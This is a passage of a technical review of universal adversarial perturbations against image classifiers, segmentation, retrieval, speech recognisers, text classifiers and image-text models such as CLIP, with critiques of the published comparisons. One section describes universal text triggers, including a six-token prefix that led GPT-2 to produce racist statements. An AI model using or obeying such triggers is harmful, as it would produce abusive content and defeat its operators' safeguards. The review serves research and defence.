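Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, make patterns without using the network's gradients or weights. The patterns are procedural noise, which computer graphics artists use to draw textures such as clouds and wood grain. One type, Perlin noise, assigns random slopes to the points of a grid, blends them smoothly across the squares and adds copies at finer scales. Passing the result through a sine function turns it into sharp, winding bands, and four parameters control the pattern. Gabor noise, the other type they tested, adds up many small striped patches at random positions.

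The group drew 1,000 patterns of each type and added them to 5,000 ImageNet validation images. Their l-infinity budget was 16 instead of 10, and they counted every wrong label, including those on images that were already misclassified without the pattern. On Inception-v3, the error was 22.3% on clean images. The median Gabor pattern raised it to 49.1%, the median Perlin pattern to 57.7% and the best Perlin pattern to 73.2%. As a control, which the founding experiment lacked, random noise that shifted every pixel value by the full 16 raised the error only to about 27%. Using the whole l-infinity budget therefore raises the error only slightly without the right structure.

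The same best pattern also raised the error rate from 29.4% to 86.7% on VGG-19 and from 25.9% to 77.4% on ResNet-50. These figures can't be compared directly with the fooling rates in the table above because both the budget and the measure differ. They still show that a fixed pattern made without knowledge of a particular network can make several networks misclassify most images.

These patterns resemble the ones Khrulkov and Oseledets computed from early layers. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, the most common wrong label appeared on at most 10% of images. This fits the idea that dense edges damage the image's own features. If the network simply classified the noise as an object, most images should receive the same wrong label.

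The founding experiment left open whether the same images resist every perturbation, and this experiment helps answer that. On each network, one group of images was misclassified under almost every pattern and another under very few. An image's sensitivity to Perlin noise correlated at about 0.9 with its sensitivity to Gabor noise. Some of this agreement is trivial, because images the network already got wrong usually count as sensitive to both. But few images resisted every pattern. On Inception-v3, 93.6% of images were misclassified under at least one of the 1,000 Perlin patterns.

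### Later methods

Several later methods replace plain noise with images closer to photographs. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) trained on artificial jigsaw images. Their training method, Cosine-UAP, minimises a cosine similarity and needs no labels. Benz adds in a summary of the work that some simple repetitive patterns can fool networks without optimisation, much as procedural noise does.

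Other researchers kept the activation objective. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) lists UAP-DL, which maximises activations using a "dilate loss". *TRM-UAP* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) maximises the ratio of positive to negative activations in the early layers.

The most recent of these methods, PSP-UAP, comes from *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*. It uses the unfinished perturbation as a source of training images. A network may classify the whole pattern as a safe but a cropped part of it as brain coral, so the pattern already contains features of many classes. At each step, PSP-UAP

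1. adds the current perturbation to random noise and cuts out ten regions, which it enlarges to full size;
2. rotates, rescales or shuffles each one;
3. measures how much the perturbation changes the network's class probabilities for each region, and gives more weight to regions where it changes them little;
4. updates the perturbation to increase the activations.

The PSP-UAP paper compares these methods on the same five networks and with the same budget as the DM-UAP comparison. The white-box results below are again averages over the five networks, and the transfer results are averages over the twenty pairs of different networks.

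| Method | Training images | White-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine-UAP | no | 84.1% | not reported |
| TRM-UAP | no | 86.4% | 60.0% |
| AT-UAP | no | 88.0% | 59.3% |
| PSP-UAP | no | 90.0% | 70.4% |
| AT-UAP | yes | 94.9% | 60.4% |
| SGA | yes | 95.9% | 63.9% |

AT-UAP appears twice because one version uses noise in place of photographs. The noise version scored 7 points lower in the white-box test but only 1 point lower in transfer. Real images may mostly help a perturbation exploit details of the surrogate, which are of little use against another network.

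PSP-UAP even beat SGA in transfer by more than 6 points. But PSP-UAP also transforms its inputs, which is known to help per-image attacks transfer, and SGA doesn't, so the result doesn't show that using photographs hurts transfer. A fairer test would give SGA the same transformations. The group also chose PSP-UAP's settings using ImageNet training images, which an attacker without data couldn't do.

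As in other comparisons, baseline results differ between papers. The PSP-UAP paper gives GD-UAP a fooling rate of 90.0% on VGG-16 and 45.9% on GoogLeNet, while GD-UAP's inventors reported 63.1% and 71.4%. Such large differences, in opposite directions, suggest different network weights or settings. PSP-UAP's lead in transfer is better supported, since the paper averaged five runs each for AT-UAP and TRM-UAP, and PSP-UAP beat both by at least 10 points.

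### Methods that don't need labels

The methods differ in what they need from the network's output, which matters for models without a fixed list of labels. The class-impression method uses labels both to build an image for each class and to compute the generator's fooling loss. Zheng and colleagues (2024), who study universal perturbations for image-text models, say class impressions are inapplicable to those models because there is no label set to build them from. An attacker could build images from a list of captions instead, but the perturbation would then depend on the captions chosen.

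Fast Feature Fool and GD-UAP need only the outputs of hidden layers. Mopuri and colleagues used GD-UAP's objective unchanged on networks that label every pixel or estimate depth. PSP-UAP's main term doesn't use labels either, but its weights depend on class probabilities, so an attacker would have to drop or replace those weights for a model that doesn't output class probabilities.

There appears to be no published test of Fast Feature Fool or GD-UAP on CLIP, ALBEF or TCL, and the methods may not work on these models. Both methods target convolutional layers, which vision transformers largely lack. Transformers also rescale their internal vectors to a nearly fixed length at many points, so an attacker would have to choose carefully where to measure the activations. Some versions of CLIP use a ResNet image encoder, which would be an easier first test.

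Another difficulty is that lengthening an embedding without changing its direction doesn't affect CLIP's retrieval. The GD-UAP paper reports that its perturbations shifted the input to VGG-16's last layer by an average of 0.87 times the input's original length with the perturbation alone and 1.14 times with noise, but it doesn't report the direction of the shift. A shift of 0.87 would turn an embedding by about 41 degrees if it were at right angles to the original vector, and not at all if it pointed the same way.

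## Experiments on models whose output is not a single label

An image-text retrieval model differs from an image classifier in at least two ways. It outputs a ranking instead of one label, and it takes in text as well as images. If a method built for classifiers does badly on such a model, either difference could be the cause. Experiments from 2017 to 2019 help to separate the two causes. Researchers computed universal perturbations for models that take in only images, only speech or only text, and many of these models output something other than a single label.

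### Segmentation: one label per pixel

A semantic segmentation network gives each pixel a label, such as road, building or person. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, attacked FCN-8s, a segmentation network built on VGG-16, using street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. The images were 1,024 by 512 pixels, so one pattern had to control 524,288 labels at once. Each label depends on a large patch of the image, and the patches overlap, so an attacker can't choose the perturbation for each label separately. The group was therefore unsure beforehand whether universal perturbations would exist for this task.

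The attacker picks a target segmentation, in which y(i, j) is the label wanted at pixel (i, j), and minimises the average cross-entropy over all pixels:

J = average over (i, j) of −log p( y(i, j) )

The search takes 60 sign steps on the gradient averaged over the training images, with an l-infinity budget of 10. Pixels can compete with each other, much as images A and B did under uncapped cross-entropy. The group used a similar remedy, setting a pixel's loss to zero once the network gives it the target label with more than 75% confidence.

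One experiment used the same target for every image, a segmentation of one arbitrary Cityscapes scene. The perturbation gave 91.0% of pixels the target label on 500 validation images, compared with 92.7% on the training images. With a smaller budget of 2, it gave 60.9% of validation pixels the target label. Some pixels would probably match the target without any perturbation, since most street scenes have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, but the 30-point difference between the two budgets must come from the stronger perturbation.

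In another experiment, the group sought a pattern that would hide pedestrians and leave all other labels unchanged. The target was the network's own segmentation, with each "person" pixel relabelled to match the nearest pixel of another class. Pedestrians cover few pixels, so when the group weighted all pixels equally, the pattern hid only 41% of pedestrian pixels. When the group gave almost all the weight to pedestrian pixels, the pattern hid 92% of them and preserved 86% of the background labels.

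The fixed-target pattern also disrupted the output of PSPNet, a different segmentation network. Metzen and colleagues measured intersection over union, the area two segmentations agree on divided by the area either one covers, averaged over classes. PSPNet's overlap with the correct segmentation fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, but its overlap with the attacker's target was only 9.5%. Similarly, the "sea lion" perturbation caused errors in classifiers it was not built for, but did not make them predict the intended label.

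Metzen and colleagues didn't run Algorithm 1 on segmentation, so their results don't show that the classifier method fails on that task. *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models* (2021) describes the method as easy to extend to segmentation. GD-UAP needed no new objective for the task, and *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* describes its segmentation attack as effective.

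### Image retrieval: a ranking

In image-to-image retrieval, a network turns a query photograph into an embedding and ranks stored photographs by how close their embeddings are to it. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*, compared a classifier's loss with two losses designed for rankings. Their study is the most useful in this section because it measures how much less effective a label-based objective is on a task without labels.

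A small example shows why such an objective can fail. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, and a classifier labels everything below 5 "church" and everything above 5 "palace". The stored images are two churches, A at 4 and B at 3, and two palaces, C at 8 and D at 10. The query is a church at 4.6, so the correct ranking is A, B, C, D. A perturbation that moves the query to 5.2 changes its label to "palace", but the ranking stays the same because A is 1.2 away, B 2.2, C 2.8 and D 4.8. Both palaces rank above both churches only once the query passes 7, the midpoint between A and D.

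The label-based loss that Li and colleagues used is

max{ Z(t) − highest other score, 0 }

where Z(t) is the classifier's score for the original label t. This is the same quantity as in the first term of Hayes and Danezis's loss, and it reaches zero when the label changes. Against a ranking, that removes the pressure on the query too early.

The pair-wise objective replaces it with a triplet loss:

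max{ α + d(far, query) − d(near, query), 0 }

In this loss, d is the distance between embeddings, "near" is an image similar to the clean query, "far" is an image from the most distant group, and α is a margin. The loss reaches zero only when the perturbed query is at least α closer to the far image than to the near one. In the table, A is the near image, D is the far image, α = 1, and the gap between the two class scores is assumed to shrink by 1 for each unit the query moves.

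| Query at | Label | Label loss | Triplet loss | Ranking | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | church | 0.4 | 5.8 | A, B, C, D | 1.00 |
| 5.2 | palace | 0 | 4.6 | A, B, C, D | 1.00 |
| 7.5 | palace | 0 | 0 | C, D, A, B | 0.57 |

The last column is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard measure of ranking quality. Each relevant item at rank i contributes 1/log₂(i + 1), and the total is divided by the ideal ranking's total, so a perfect order scores 1. The list-wise objective targets NDCG directly. NDCG has no usable gradient because ranks change in jumps, so Li and colleagues approximate one from pairs of stored images, weighting each pair by how much swapping the two would change NDCG.

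They tested six models, each combining one of three networks with one of two ways of pooling a layer's output into an embedding (MAC or GeM). For the label loss, they grouped the training images by their embeddings and trained a classifier with the group numbers as labels. They reported the mean dropping rate, which is the average percentage by which retrieval scores fell, on two collections of landmark photographs and their revised versions.

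| Model | Label loss | Pair-wise | List-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, MAC | 15.5% | 44.4% | 48.3% |
| AlexNet, GeM | 43.5% | 54.1% | 56.9% |
| VGG-16, MAC | 61.8% | 66.9% | 68.0% |
| VGG-16, GeM | 57.6% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| ResNet-101, MAC | 31.3% | 59.7% | 62.6% |
| ResNet-101, GeM | 23.8% | 66.7% | 68.5% |

The list-wise objective did best on every model, but most of the gain came from replacing the label loss with the simpler pair-wise one. The label loss trailed the list-wise objective by only 6 points on VGG-16 but by 45 on ResNet-101 with GeM. The label loss does better than the four-item example suggests, probably because a fixed pattern strong enough to move resistant images across a boundary also moves many others well past it.

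The size of the images mattered as much as the loss. Classifiers usually receive images of one size, whereas retrieval systems accept many sizes. When Li and colleagues computed the list-wise perturbation at a fixed 362 by 362 pixels, the dropping rate for AlexNet with GeM was 16.9%, compared with 56.9% when they randomly resized the images and the pattern during the search. A classifier method applied unchanged to retrieval could therefore get poor results because of image size rather than the lack of labels.

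The perturbations transferred well between models that shared a network and differed only in pooling, with dropping rates of 35% to 68%, but the rates were only 8% to 24% between different networks. When the group tried 100 perturbed queries on Google Images, 62.9% of the images retrieved for the clean queries were missing from the new results. This figure is hard to interpret without the same measurement for random noise, since a live search engine may return different images after any small change to the query.

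### Speech recognition: a transcript

A speech recogniser outputs a string of characters, and almost any disturbance can change one of them. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, therefore required more than a changed output for an attack to succeed. They counted the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the clean recording's transcript into the perturbed recording's, and divided by the length of the clean transcript. The attack succeeds if this character error rate exceeds 0.5. Changing "test sentence" to "test sentense" takes one edit in 13 characters, a rate of 0.08, so it doesn't count as a success. Like the fooling rate, the measure doesn't depend on whether the clean output was right.

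The group kept the outer loop of Algorithm 1 but had to replace DeepFool, because a transcript involves a decision for every slice of audio and there is no single boundary to cross. The error rate itself is no help to a gradient search. Akhtar and Mian describe the same difficulty with word error rates. Neekhara and colleagues find each push r by minimising

c‖r‖² − CTC( x + v + r, clean transcript )

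where x is the recording and v the current pattern. CTC (connectionist temporal classification) is the sequence version of cross-entropy. It takes the negative log of the total probability of a transcript, summed over all the ways of spreading its characters across the audio. The first term, weighted by c, keeps the push small.

They computed the pattern on Mozilla's DeepSpeech from 5,000 recordings. The pattern has 150,000 values, about nine seconds of sound, and they cut it or padded it with silence to fit each recording. The table gives success rates on unseen recordings for DeepSpeech and for a recogniser based on WaveNet, which they did not use to compute the pattern.

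| l-infinity budget | Peak of the pattern relative to the speech | DeepSpeech | WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | about 1.2% | 72.5% | 27.0% |
| 200 | about 1.6% | 80.5% | 31.2% |
| 300 | about 2.4% | 89.1% | 42.1% |
| 400 | about 3.2% | 88.2% | 63.3% |

On DeepSpeech, random noise with the same peak was much less successful than the universal perturbation, so loudness alone doesn't explain the perturbation's success. The group didn't report this control for WaveNet. When the budget increased from 300 to 400, success rose by 21 points on WaveNet but fell slightly on DeepSpeech. Part of the rise on WaveNet may be due to sensitivity to louder noise.

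Researchers have since developed targeted versions, which force the model to output a chosen transcript. *DUAP* (2026) cites these, along with universal noise computed on several surrogate models at once to improve transfer. Its own method uses one noise pattern to attack both speech recognition and speaker recognition.

### Text: words in place of small changes

An attacker can raise a pixel value by 2, but there is no equally small change to a word. The usual substitute for a universal perturbation is a short, fixed sequence of words that the attacker inserts into every input. A limit on the number of words replaces the limit on the norm, but a reader can still see the added words.

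Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, search for words to insert by moving the embedding of each inserted word along the gradient of the classifier's loss, then replacing the word with the one whose embedding is nearest to the new point. These classifiers still output a single label, so the experiment changes only the kind of input. On news articles in four categories, inserting "abandonware" at the beginning reduced the accuracy of an LSTM, a network that processes words in sequence, from 93.4% to 49.7%.

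That result holds for only one of the three networks tested. With one inserted word, the other two kept accuracies of 87.9% and 89.1%. With three words, all three networks fell to between 25% and 29%, where guessing would give 25%. Inserting five random words lowered accuracy by only about five points. The most common wrong category was science and technology, a pattern similar to the dominant labels on GoogLeNet.

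Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, applied one search to several kinds of output and changed only the loss. If e is the embedding of the current word at some position and e′ that of a candidate, then

(e′ − e) · ∇L

estimates how much the swap would change the loss L, averaged over a batch of inputs. The search computes this for the whole vocabulary, tries the most promising words on the batch and keeps the sequences with the lowest loss.

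In reading comprehension, a model answers a question by selecting a span of words from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues inserted a sequence containing a false answer into the paragraph and used the cross-entropy for the start and end of that answer as the loss. On BiDAF, the model they attacked, one sequence made the model answer "new york" to 46.7% of "where" questions. When they replaced "new york" with "los angeles" without searching for new surrounding words, the success rate was 49.2%. The surrounding words evidently lead the model to treat whatever is between them as a place. Sequences computed for four question types had success rates of 4% to 50% on three other models.

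No short prefix could make GPT-2, a language model that continues a given text, produce one exact continuation for every input. The group instead aimed for a type of content, searching for a prefix that raised the probability of a set of racist sentences. With a prefix of six tokens (words or parts of words), 63 of 100 outputs contained an explicitly racist statement. The share was 58% on a version of GPT-2 three times as large, which the search hadn't used.

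Many of these sequences are nonsense. "Zoning tapping fiennes" lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, but a simple filter could catch it. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports sequences that look natural to people, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) still treats detectability as a problem to solve. *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification* (2019) uses a method closer to the image version, adding one small vector to every token's embedding, but an attacker who can only type text can't do this.

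### The missing label as an explanation

Natural language inference, one of the text tasks, also depends on a relation between two inputs. It is the text-only counterpart of visual entailment, with a first sentence in place of the image. When Wallace and colleagues put "nobody" in front of the second sentence, one model's accuracy on pairs where the first sentence supports the second fell from 89.5% to 0.03%. "Nobody" is strongly associated with contradiction in the training data, and the model may have relied on that word alone, so the drop doesn't show that its handling of the relation is fragile.

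The reverse attack mostly failed. On contradictory pairs, the five best words lowered accuracy by an average of only 8 to 19 points, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict support when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed word can't increase the overlap for every pair. A universal change may therefore break matches more easily than it creates them, and an attack on retrieval only has to break them.

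Universal perturbations worked on label maps, rankings and transcripts once the objective fitted the output, so the lack of a single label can't by itself explain why classifier methods have trouble with image-text models. An unsuitable loss can still account for much of the trouble. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, which involved no text, it weakened the attack by 6 to 45 points. Attributing the trouble to the second modality would require an experiment in which a shortfall remains after the attacker switches to a ranking loss. The experiment would also have to rule out the vision transformer as the cause, since none of the image models discussed here was one.

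## Classifier methods tested on image-text models

When Fang and colleagues ran the original algorithm and GAP on image-text models, they first had to replace the loss, because these models have no fixed list of labels. Any shortfall in their results therefore can't be blamed on a loss built around classes. In place of cross-entropy, they used the cosine distance between the embedding of the perturbed image and that of its caption:

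1 − cos( f_I(x + v), f_T(t) )

Here f_I is the image encoder, f_T the text encoder, x the image, t a matching caption and v the perturbation. The attacker tries to maximize this distance.

Replacing the cross-entropy loss is simple for GAP, which trains a generator to output one fixed pattern. The original universal perturbation algorithm has no cross-entropy loss to replace. It computes each update with DeepFool, which needs class scores, so that step must have changed, and the version tested on image-text models only loosely follows the original method.

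### GAP on six image-text models

The group computed the perturbations from 30,000 training images, with a budget of 12/255. The six models were ALBEF, TCL, BLIP, X-VLM (a further image-text model) and two versions of CLIP, one with a ViT-B/16 image encoder and one with a ResNet-101. The original algorithm did worse than GAP. In caption retrieval (finding the captions for an image) on Flickr30K, GAP succeeded in 47% to 90% of cases when the surrogate and target were the same model, and in 7% to 49% when they differed.

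An earlier version of the paper gives rates of 48% to 84% for the white-box tests and 11% to 63% for transfer. Both versions show a drop from white-box to transfer, but their best transfer rates differ by 14 points, so small differences between GAP and other methods are weak evidence that one method is better.

The MSCOCO results allow a comparison with two methods made for image-text models. ETU, proposed in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Huang and Bai, 2024), changes only the image. C-PGC, from Fang's group, changes the image and replaces one word of the caption. Two of the six GAP rows, those with BLIP and the ResNet version of CLIP as surrogates, repeat the Flickr30K figures, presumably because of a copying error. The table below therefore averages over the other four surrogates and the twenty transfer pairs that start from them.

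| Method | Changes | Caption retrieval, white-box | Caption retrieval, transfer | Image retrieval, white-box | Image retrieval, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | image | 92.7% | 35.8% | 90.4% | 35.0% |
| ETU | image | 92.2% | 34.7% | 91.9% | 35.0% |
| C-PGC | image and one word | 97.6% | 59.8% | 95.7% | 66.4% |

GAP and ETU transferred about equally well, which suggests that GAP's origin in image classification isn't what holds it back. C-PGC leads by 24 points in caption retrieval and 31 in image retrieval, but it also changes the text and uses a different loss and generator, so the table can't show which of these produced the lead.

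Fang's group also measured how far the perturbations moved images and captions apart in embedding space, relative to their original distance. A GAP pattern computed on TCL increased the distance by 24.3 (apparently in percent) on TCL itself, by 4.0 on ALBEF, and by about 0.1 on the two CLIP models. A pattern computed on BLIP moved images slightly closer to their captions on the ViT version of CLIP. Patterns optimised to separate images from captions on one model therefore often separate them very little on another.

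Fang and colleagues ran the older methods with an adapted loss that compares the image with its caption, so the text took part in the search. This doesn't quite match their explanation that the older methods use only the image. The perturbation itself was still image-only, as was GAP's generator, which never receives a caption.

### An objective with and without captions

Zhang, Huang and Bai provide a cleaner contrast. They had no earlier universal attack to compare ETU with, so they built two simple baselines. The unimodal attack, UniA, maximises the sum over all images of

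ℓ( f_I(x + v), f_I(x) )

while the multimodal attack, MulA, adds a term for the caption:

ℓ( f_I(x + v), f_I(x) ) + ℓ( f_I(x + v), f_T(t) )

The function ℓ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. UniA uses no labels or captions and only pushes the image's embedding away from its original position. Both attacks change only the image, with the same perturbation limit of 12/255 and the same gradient search, so any difference in their results comes from the caption term.

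The table gives success rates at R@1 on Flickr30K for perturbations computed on CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder.

| Target | Caption retrieval, UniA | Caption retrieval, MulA | Image retrieval, UniA | Image retrieval, MulA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 (white-box) | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.1% | 94.9% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 32.8% | 42.5% | 43.8% | 48.4% |
| CLIP, ResNet-101 | 28.4% | 35.9% | 33.9% | 38.5% |
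| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 19.8% | 21.8% | 29.2% | 31.1% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 14.5% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 27.9% |
| ALBEF | 6.4% | 8.9% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| TCL | 8.5% | 13.4% | 13.7% | 17.2% |

The caption term made no difference in the white-box test for caption retrieval. In transfer, it added 2 to 10 points, a small part of the gap between the surrogate and the target models. Even with captions in the objective, the rate fell from 92% on the surrogate to 9% on ALBEF.

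The gap is even wider when results beyond the first are counted. At R@10, where an attack succeeds only if no correct caption remains in the top ten, UniA's success rate was 78.7% on its own surrogate, 14.4% on the ResNet-50 CLIP and 1.3% on ALBEF. On ALBEF, the perturbation sometimes reordered the top results but almost never removed all the correct captions from the top ten.

Zhang, Huang and Bai conclude from this comparison that an attack on these models has to consider both images and text. Their results for other surrogates don't support that as a general rule. The next table shows how many points the caption term added in caption retrieval, averaged over the targets. For the ResNet-50 surrogate, the table leaves out TCL as a target because the Flickr30K figures for that pair repeat those for ViT-B/16.

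| Surrogate | White-box, Flickr30K | Transfer, Flickr30K | Transfer, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | +0.1 | +5.5 | +5.9 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | +2.2 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| ALBEF | +3.0 | +0.5 | +1.8 |
| TCL | +3.3 | −1.2 | −2.8 |

The caption term clearly helped transfer from only one of the four surrogates. It lowered the success rate from 21.6% to 17.5% for transfer from TCL to ALBEF but raised it from 20.8% to 25.3% for transfer from ALBEF to TCL, although the two models have the same architecture. The Flickr30K test set has only about 1,000 images, so a change of one or two percentage points could be chance. However, the averages for ViT-B/16 and TCL changed in the same direction on both datasets, which makes it more likely that the effect depends on the surrogate.

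The group used the same test set to compute the perturbations and to measure their success, so the white-box rates on Flickr30K don't show how well the perturbations work on new images. Fang's group and the founding experiment used separate images for the two steps. The overlap probably doesn't matter much here, because the group also tried the ViT-B/16 perturbations from Flickr30K on MSCOCO, where UniA succeeded in 95.5% of cases on its own surrogate.

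### How much of the transfer is real

Some of the transfer rates are similar across surrogates. Against CLIP with ViT-B/32, UniA patterns from the ResNet-50 CLIP, ALBEF and TCL succeeded in 17.8%, 17.0% and 17.4% of cases. Against ViT-B/16, the same three surrogates gave 8.2%, 7.4% and 8.2%. If transfer depended on what was learned from the surrogate, the rates would probably differ more. Any strong pattern may achieve similar rates against these targets.

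Testing a random pattern at 12/255 would answer the question, but neither group's tables include one. If the random rate for ViT-B/32 were around 17%, the 19.8% rate for transfer from ViT-B/16 would also be little better than random.

*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2026) reports results for a more recent classifier method, stochastic gradient aggregation, which was developed by Liu and colleagues and sums gradients before taking their sign. In caption retrieval, a pattern computed on CLIP with ViT-B/16 succeeded in 92.4% of cases on that same model (white-box), 38.4% on the ResNet-50 CLIP and 8.5% on ALBEF. On all six models it was not computed on, its success rates lie between those of UniA and MulA. The method had averaged 61% in transfer between five convolutional classifiers, so its ability to transfer largely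 did not carry over to image-text models. The figures need some caution because a few baseline rows in the same table repeat numbers that the 2024 paper gives for variants of ETU.

### Reasons given for the shortfall

Researchers have offered about six reasons why methods from image classification do badly on image-text models. Most of these reasons are supported mainly by argument, and the relevant experiments usually changed several things at once.

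Experiments have tested the lack of a fixed label set, at least indirectly, and it doesn't explain much. An attacker has to give up cross-entropy, but the replacement losses work. UniA, which uses no labels, succeeded in 79% to 94% of white-box cases in caption retrieval on four surrogates. Neither group compared these losses with one that treats a list of captions or class names as labels, so a label-based loss might transfer better or worse.

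Zhang, Huang and Bai argue that the number of captions per image matters, but they don't test this. Each image has several correct captions, and one caption may also fit several images. To make caption retrieval fail, the attacker has to keep all five correct captions out of first place. Image retrieval fails if a single correct match does, so it should be easier to attack. It was easier on all six targets when the attack was transferred from ViT-B/16. But on MSCOCO, UniA patterns transferred from TCL to ALBEF succeeded in 43.6% of cases in caption retrieval and only 36.9% in image retrieval, and caption retrieval was also easier to attack in transfer from ALBEF to TCL. The models' accuracy before any attack also differs between the two directions. A proper test would repeat the caption search with only one correct caption per image among the candidates, which would be easy to do.

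The reason Fang and colleagues stress most, that the text is left unchanged, has been partly tested. Zhang, Bai and Huang built an attack that adds the same pattern to every image and replaces the most important word of every caption with a word chosen in advance. They then tested the attack without the image change and without the text change. The surrogate was again CLIP with ViT-B/16. Each table cell gives the success rate for caption retrieval, then for image retrieval.

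| What the attack changes | CLIP, ResNet-50 | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 67.4% / 76.4% | 20.3% / 21.2% | 24.3% / 24.4% |
| Caption only | 40.5% / 74.4% | 22.7% / 58.0% | 35.3% / 69.1% |
| Both | 76.6% / 88.5% | 41.0% / 70.3% | 52.4% / 77.0% |

Changing the text as well as the image clearly raises the attack's success rate. On ALBEF and TCL, replacing one word had more effect than the whole image pattern, especially in image retrieval. But the text change is a second attack and doesn't make the image pattern transfer any better. It works on most models because a caption may no longer describe the photograph once its most important word is replaced, so a model that then returns a different photograph hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

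The first row of the table is also evidence against the text as the main explanation. With the captions unchanged, the image pattern reached 20.3% on ALBEF, compared with 8.9% for MulA with the same surrogate and budget. The later attack searches differently and trains on more varied versions of the images, and these changes were enough to more than double the rate.

No experiment has yet isolated the effect of fusion layers. Zhang, Huang and Bai suggest that ALBEF and TCL resist perturbations from CLIP partly because their architecture is different. Neither UniA nor MulA uses the fusion layers when searching for a perturbation, but this hardly protects the models in a white-box test, where UniA still succeeded in 79% of cases on ALBEF and 90% on TCL. Transfer isn't guaranteed even when both models have fusion layers, since UniA perturbations transferred between ALBEF and TCL in only about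 21% of cases. A test could isolate the layers' effect by ranking ALBEF's results under the same perturbation, once by cosine similarity alone and once with the fusion layers.

Differences in pre-training are a more plausible reason. Perturbations from CLIP with ViT-B/16 worked better on the four other CLIP models than on ALBEF and TCL, even though ALBEF and TCL also use a ViT-B/16 image encoder. Zhang, Bai and Huang take this to mean that models trained with similar objectives share weaknesses. However, UniA perturbations from the ResNet-50 CLIP succeeded in only 8% to 18% of cases on the other CLIP models, so a shared objective isn't enough for perturbations to transfer well.

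Image size could explain the pattern just as well. In these experiments, the CLIP models take images of 224 by 224 pixels, while ALBEF and TCL take 384 by 384. The group therefore enlarged perturbations transferred from CLIP to ALBEF or TCL and shrank those transferred the other way, but didn't need to resize those transferred within the CLIP family. Every transfer between models with different kinds of training also involved a change in image size, so the results can't separate the effect of training from that of resizing. Li and colleagues found that resizing can matter a great deal in image-to-image retrieval.

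The last reason is that an image-text model may serve several tasks, so a perturbation that disrupts retrieval may not affect what another task depends on. With the UniA pattern from CLIP, ALBEF's accuracy in visual grounding fell only from 51.2% to 49.6% on the validation set. BLIP's CIDEr score, an automatic measure of caption quality, fell about 7%, from 131.4 to 122.3. These experiments don't isolate the cause of the weaker effect, because the model and dataset changed along with the task, and patterns from CLIP barely affect ALBEF even in retrieval.

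A slightly better comparison uses ALBEF for both tasks. The ETU pattern computed on ALBEF succeeded in 83% of cases when the model retrieved captions, but it lowered the accuracy of the version tuned for grounding only from 51.2% to 45.5%. The two measures aren't equivalent, and tuning changes the model's weights, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that the task itself affects how well the attack works.

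### A shortfall in transfer

The white-box results contradict most of the original claim. GAP with a new loss, UniA and gradient aggregation all broke most correct matches on most of the models they were computed on. BLIP was the main exception, with GAP breaking 47% of its correct matches in caption retrieval on Flickr30K. The methods fall short mainly when their perturbations are transferred to other models, and so do methods with no connection to image classification. *MAA* (2025), which proposes a per-image attack on image-text models, describes existing image perturbations as far less effective on models they were not computed on. The per-image perturbations that Lu's group computed on ALBEF also had little effect on CLIP without the caption change.

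UniA patterns made on CLIP's ViT-B/16 succeeded on the ResNet-50 CLIP in 32.8% of cases, but those made on the ResNet-50 succeeded on ViT-B/16 in only 8.2%. Benz and colleagues found the same asymmetry between transformers and ResNets used as ordinary classifiers, so part of the problem exists even without text. Comparing GAP's transfer between convolutional classifiers with its transfer between image-text models therefore doesn't separate the effect of text from the effect of changing the image encoder.

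### What a fair test would hold fixed

CLIP allows a better test because the same image encoder can do both classification and retrieval. An experimenter could compute one perturbation with a classifier loss over the label names and another with a caption-based loss, using the same training images, budget and number of steps. The experimenter would then test each perturbation on both tasks, using the same new photographs, which need both labels and captions. Counting the correct answers that became wrong in each task would avoid the mismatch between fooling rates and retrieval success. If the classifier perturbation broke classification but left retrieval mostly intact, the original claim would have good support.

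A transfer test would apply the same two perturbations to a second model, again on both tasks. Both models should take images of the same size, so that the pattern doesn't need resizing. A random pattern with the same budget should show how many matches break without an optimized perturbation. Every method should either leave the text unchanged or use the same replacement word. Testing pairs of ResNets, pairs of transformers and mixed pairs separately would show how much of the loss in transfer comes from the image encoder. If transfer fell by the same amount in classification and retrieval, the captions would have little to do with the drop.

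## From class boundaries to image-text matching: a derivation and its tests

Fang and colleagues had to change the DeepFool step of the original universal algorithm to run it on image-text models. *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) kept the step but treated every caption in the collection as a class. Its method, released as MUAP, pushes images across the boundaries between captions.

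### Captions as class weights

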